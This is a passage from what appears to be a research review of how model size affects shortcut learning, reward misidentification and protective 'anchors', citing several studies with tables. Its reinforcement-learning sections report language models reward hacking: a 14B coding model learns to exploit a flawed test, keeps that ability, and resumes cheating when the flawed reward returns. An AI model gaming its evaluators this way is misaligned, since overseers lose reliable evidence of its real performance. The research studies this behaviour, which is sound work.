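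Suppose there are 3,000 training examples, and the competing cue is wrong in 300 of them. The intended cue is noisy and is wrong in 20%. A network has to memorise the examples its cue gets wrong, which means 300 if it follows the competing cue and 600 if it follows the intended one. If training favours the solution that needs less memorisation, it will favour the competing cue. Now suppose the training set keeps only 300 of the examples where the competing cue is right, along with the 300 where it is wrong. Following the competing cue still means memorising 300 examples, but following the intended cue means memorising only 120, so the same preference would favour the intended cue.

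With this kind of subsampling, a large network trained on only 3.4% of the hair-colour data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for a small network trained with weighting. Their average errors were about the same. Wider networks trained with subsampling had lower error both on the worst group and on average. In simulations, increasing model size was harmful only when the competing cue was both right in most examples and much less noisy than the intended cue.

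The same rare examples can protect a large network or fail to, depending on how developers use them. Memorisation should be less of a problem for policies continually trained on newly generated levels than for models fine-tuned on a fixed dataset.

*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) gives a more recent theory of ordinary training, without weights for rare groups. Bombari and Mondelli measure reliance by combining the competing cue from one example with the intended cue from an unrelated one. If the output varies with the first example's label, the model relies on the competing cue. Linear regression without a penalty on its coefficients shows no such reliance on average, but adding a penalty can create it.

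They then study a much wider nonlinear model in which only the last layer trains. They prove that it behaves like linear regression with an effective penalty of

κ′ = a/n + bκ/p,

where n is the number of training examples, p the number of parameters and κ the penalty the developer chose. The positive constants a and b depend on the input's dimension and the type of nonlinearity. Even with κ = 0, the effective penalty is positive, so the wide model can rely on the competing cue where unpenalised linear regression would not. But p then drops out of the formula. In this theory, once a model is much wider than its dataset, making it wider still does not increase its reliance on the competing cue.

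### Larger reward models

A larger reward model can look more accurate and still train a policy to do the wrong thing. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on comparisons between recorded robot runs. In a task where an arm had to reach a target, the reward model judged 96.6% of test comparisons correctly, but a policy trained on it made the arm spin fast because speed was slightly correlated with reward in the recordings. The arm succeeded in 10% of attempts, compared with 83% when the policy was trained on the true reward.

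The researchers also compared a small reward model (hidden layers of 128 and 64 units) with a larger one (three hidden layers of 256 units). The table shows how far each was from the true reward, where zero means the learned and true rewards are equivalent.

| States used for the comparison | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Those in the reward model's training data | 0.233 | 0.210 |
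| Those the policy reached in reinforcement learning | 0.598 | 0.707 |

The larger reward model matched the true reward more closely on familiar states but less closely on the states that mattered for the policy. The effect on policies depended on the amount of data. With 780 comparisons, larger reward models led to worse policies. With 52,326 comparisons, the policy for a robot that fed a patient improved steadily as the reward model grew, while the policy for a reaching arm improved at first and then became worse than the one trained with the smallest reward model. None of these reward models had an anchor.

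*The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) applies the same protection to reward models of three sizes. These models judge answers about images, and they tend to use shortcuts found in only one kind of input, such as the text. The protection changes the weights of training examples as the model learns. On data unlike the training set, it raised average accuracy by 6.4 points at 2 billion parameters, 6.8 at 4 billion and 10.4 at 8 billion. Without it, models of all three sizes did poorly on the hardest tests.

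*DynaCF*, which also reweights examples, showed the opposite pattern, with its smaller model gaining more. The two methods used different models and tests. The larger model in *DynaCF* also started from a higher score, which left it less room to improve.

### Reinforcement learning at several sizes

Reinforcement learning can lead to reward hacking, in which a policy earns a flawed reward without doing the intended task. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) write that this can become more common as models grow more complex, and cite experiments from 2022. In those experiments, more capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one, sometimes with a sudden drop in true reward. Capability included network size, training time, the precision of the agent's actions and noise in its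 observations, so the general conclusion is not about network size alone.

In a newer test, Çağatan and Zhao trained language models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on their text games. Training raised the reward the models observed but did not improve the hidden score, and sometimes lowered it. The pattern held across sizes. The researchers attribute it to the models' initial skill, which lets them find a rewarding strategy quickly and repeat it before they discover a safer one. Changing the prompts and adding a bonus for varied actions did not fix the problem.

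The evidence is thinnest for the largest model. It had three runs in only two games, both of which have identical observed and hidden rewards. It had fewer runs in the two games where these rewards differ, because of the cost of training.

Beigi and colleagues noticed that larger models trained on a flawed reward began to reason explicitly about how to satisfy it. Before cheating became common, their 14-billion-parameter model got better first at judging whether a solution was correct, then at predicting whether the flawed test would accept it, and finally at working out how to exploit the difference. Removing the internal activity associated with these abilities reduced cheating but largely preserved coding accuracy, so skill at exploiting a test is at least partly separate from skill at the task.

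The model also kept its ability to cheat after the researchers switched to a correct reward and cheating subsided. It could still explain how to exploit the test when asked, and it quickly resumed cheating when they brought back the flawed reward. Learning to exploit one evaluator might also make a model better at gaming an anchor, though the experiment did not include an anchor.

### Results that point in different directions

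The table compares findings from studies of models that differ in size or general ability, with B standing for billions of parameters.

| Study | Models | Anchor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | Widths from 1 to 96 | More weight for rare groups | Worst-group error rose from 25.6% to over 60% |
| Sagawa and colleagues | Increasing widths | Fewer examples from common groups | Worst-group error fell as width increased |
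| *The Devil Is in the Details* | 2B, 4B, 8B | Changing weights for examples | Gains of 6.4, 6.8 and 10.4 points |
| *DynaCF* | 4B, 8B | Less weight for pairs ranked by surface features | Gains of 8.7 and 4.6 points |
| Cho and colleagues | 3B, 7B | Separate reward for the vision encoder | Gain of 2.0 points at both sizes |
| PAPO | 3B, 7B | Reward for depending on the image | The best weight at 3B made the 7B model collapse without further restraint |
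| Gerigk and colleagues | Robot policies with different backbones | None in this comparison | General ability did not predict resistance to shortcuts |
| *Of Chains and Gains* | 7B, 32B | None | After training, the 7B model largely ignored its written description, while the 32B model still followed it |
| Çağatan and Zhao | 1.5B to 14B | None | Training failed to improve the hidden score across sizes |

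Very few studies vary only capacity while holding the anchor fixed. In the table, only Sagawa and colleagues come close. They widened a single architecture, but studied image classifiers rather than policies. Pretrained models of different sizes also differ in what they learned before the anchor was applied. A study may also change the anchor between sizes, as in PAPO, where the larger model needed extra penalties to stay stable.

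The effect of skill is just as hard to isolate. In the experiments on needless web searches, tags triggered the wrong tool mainly on tasks where the model had become good at using that tool, but those tasks also differed from the others in other ways. For a cleaner test, researchers could train one architecture at several widths with the same anchor at the same weight. They could then compare the policies in a cue-conflict test, once when they earn equal task reward and once after equal amounts of training.

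### Reading the cue better and gaming more cheaply

The payoff example from the discussion of competing rewards suggests how such mixed results could arise. There, real reliance beats gaming only if

c < ε + k,

where c and ε are the losses from following the intended and the competing cue, and k is the extra loss from gaming. A more capable model may read the intended cue more accurately, which lowers c. It may also find cheaper ways to game the anchor, which lowers k. The following table uses hypothetical values of c and k for three models, with ε = 0.02 and an anchor reward of λ = 0.1 throughout.

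| Model | c | k | Ignores the anchor | Relies on the intended cue | Games the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Medium | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 1.05 | 1.07 |
| Large | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.98 | 1.09 | 1.08 |

The small and large models get the most reward by relying on the intended cue, while the medium model gets the most by gaming the anchor. Protection would therefore appear to weaken with size in a study of only the small and medium models, and to strengthen with size in a study of only the medium and large ones. The large model would rely on the intended cue even without an anchor, because its c is below ε.

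That last result assumes that ε stays the same, but a more capable model might also use the competing cue better. If the large model reduced ε to 0.005, gaming would earn 1.094, slightly more than the 1.09 from real reliance. Memorisation has a similar effect. The wide networks that memorised rare examples no longer lost anything in training by following the competing cue, although the cue still failed on new images.

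These payoffs also describe finished policies, and a model may need a lot of training to find the most rewarding one. Beigi and colleagues' coding model improved at the real task for about 100 steps before cheating took over. Whether an anchor appears to work could likewise depend on when in training researchers test the model.
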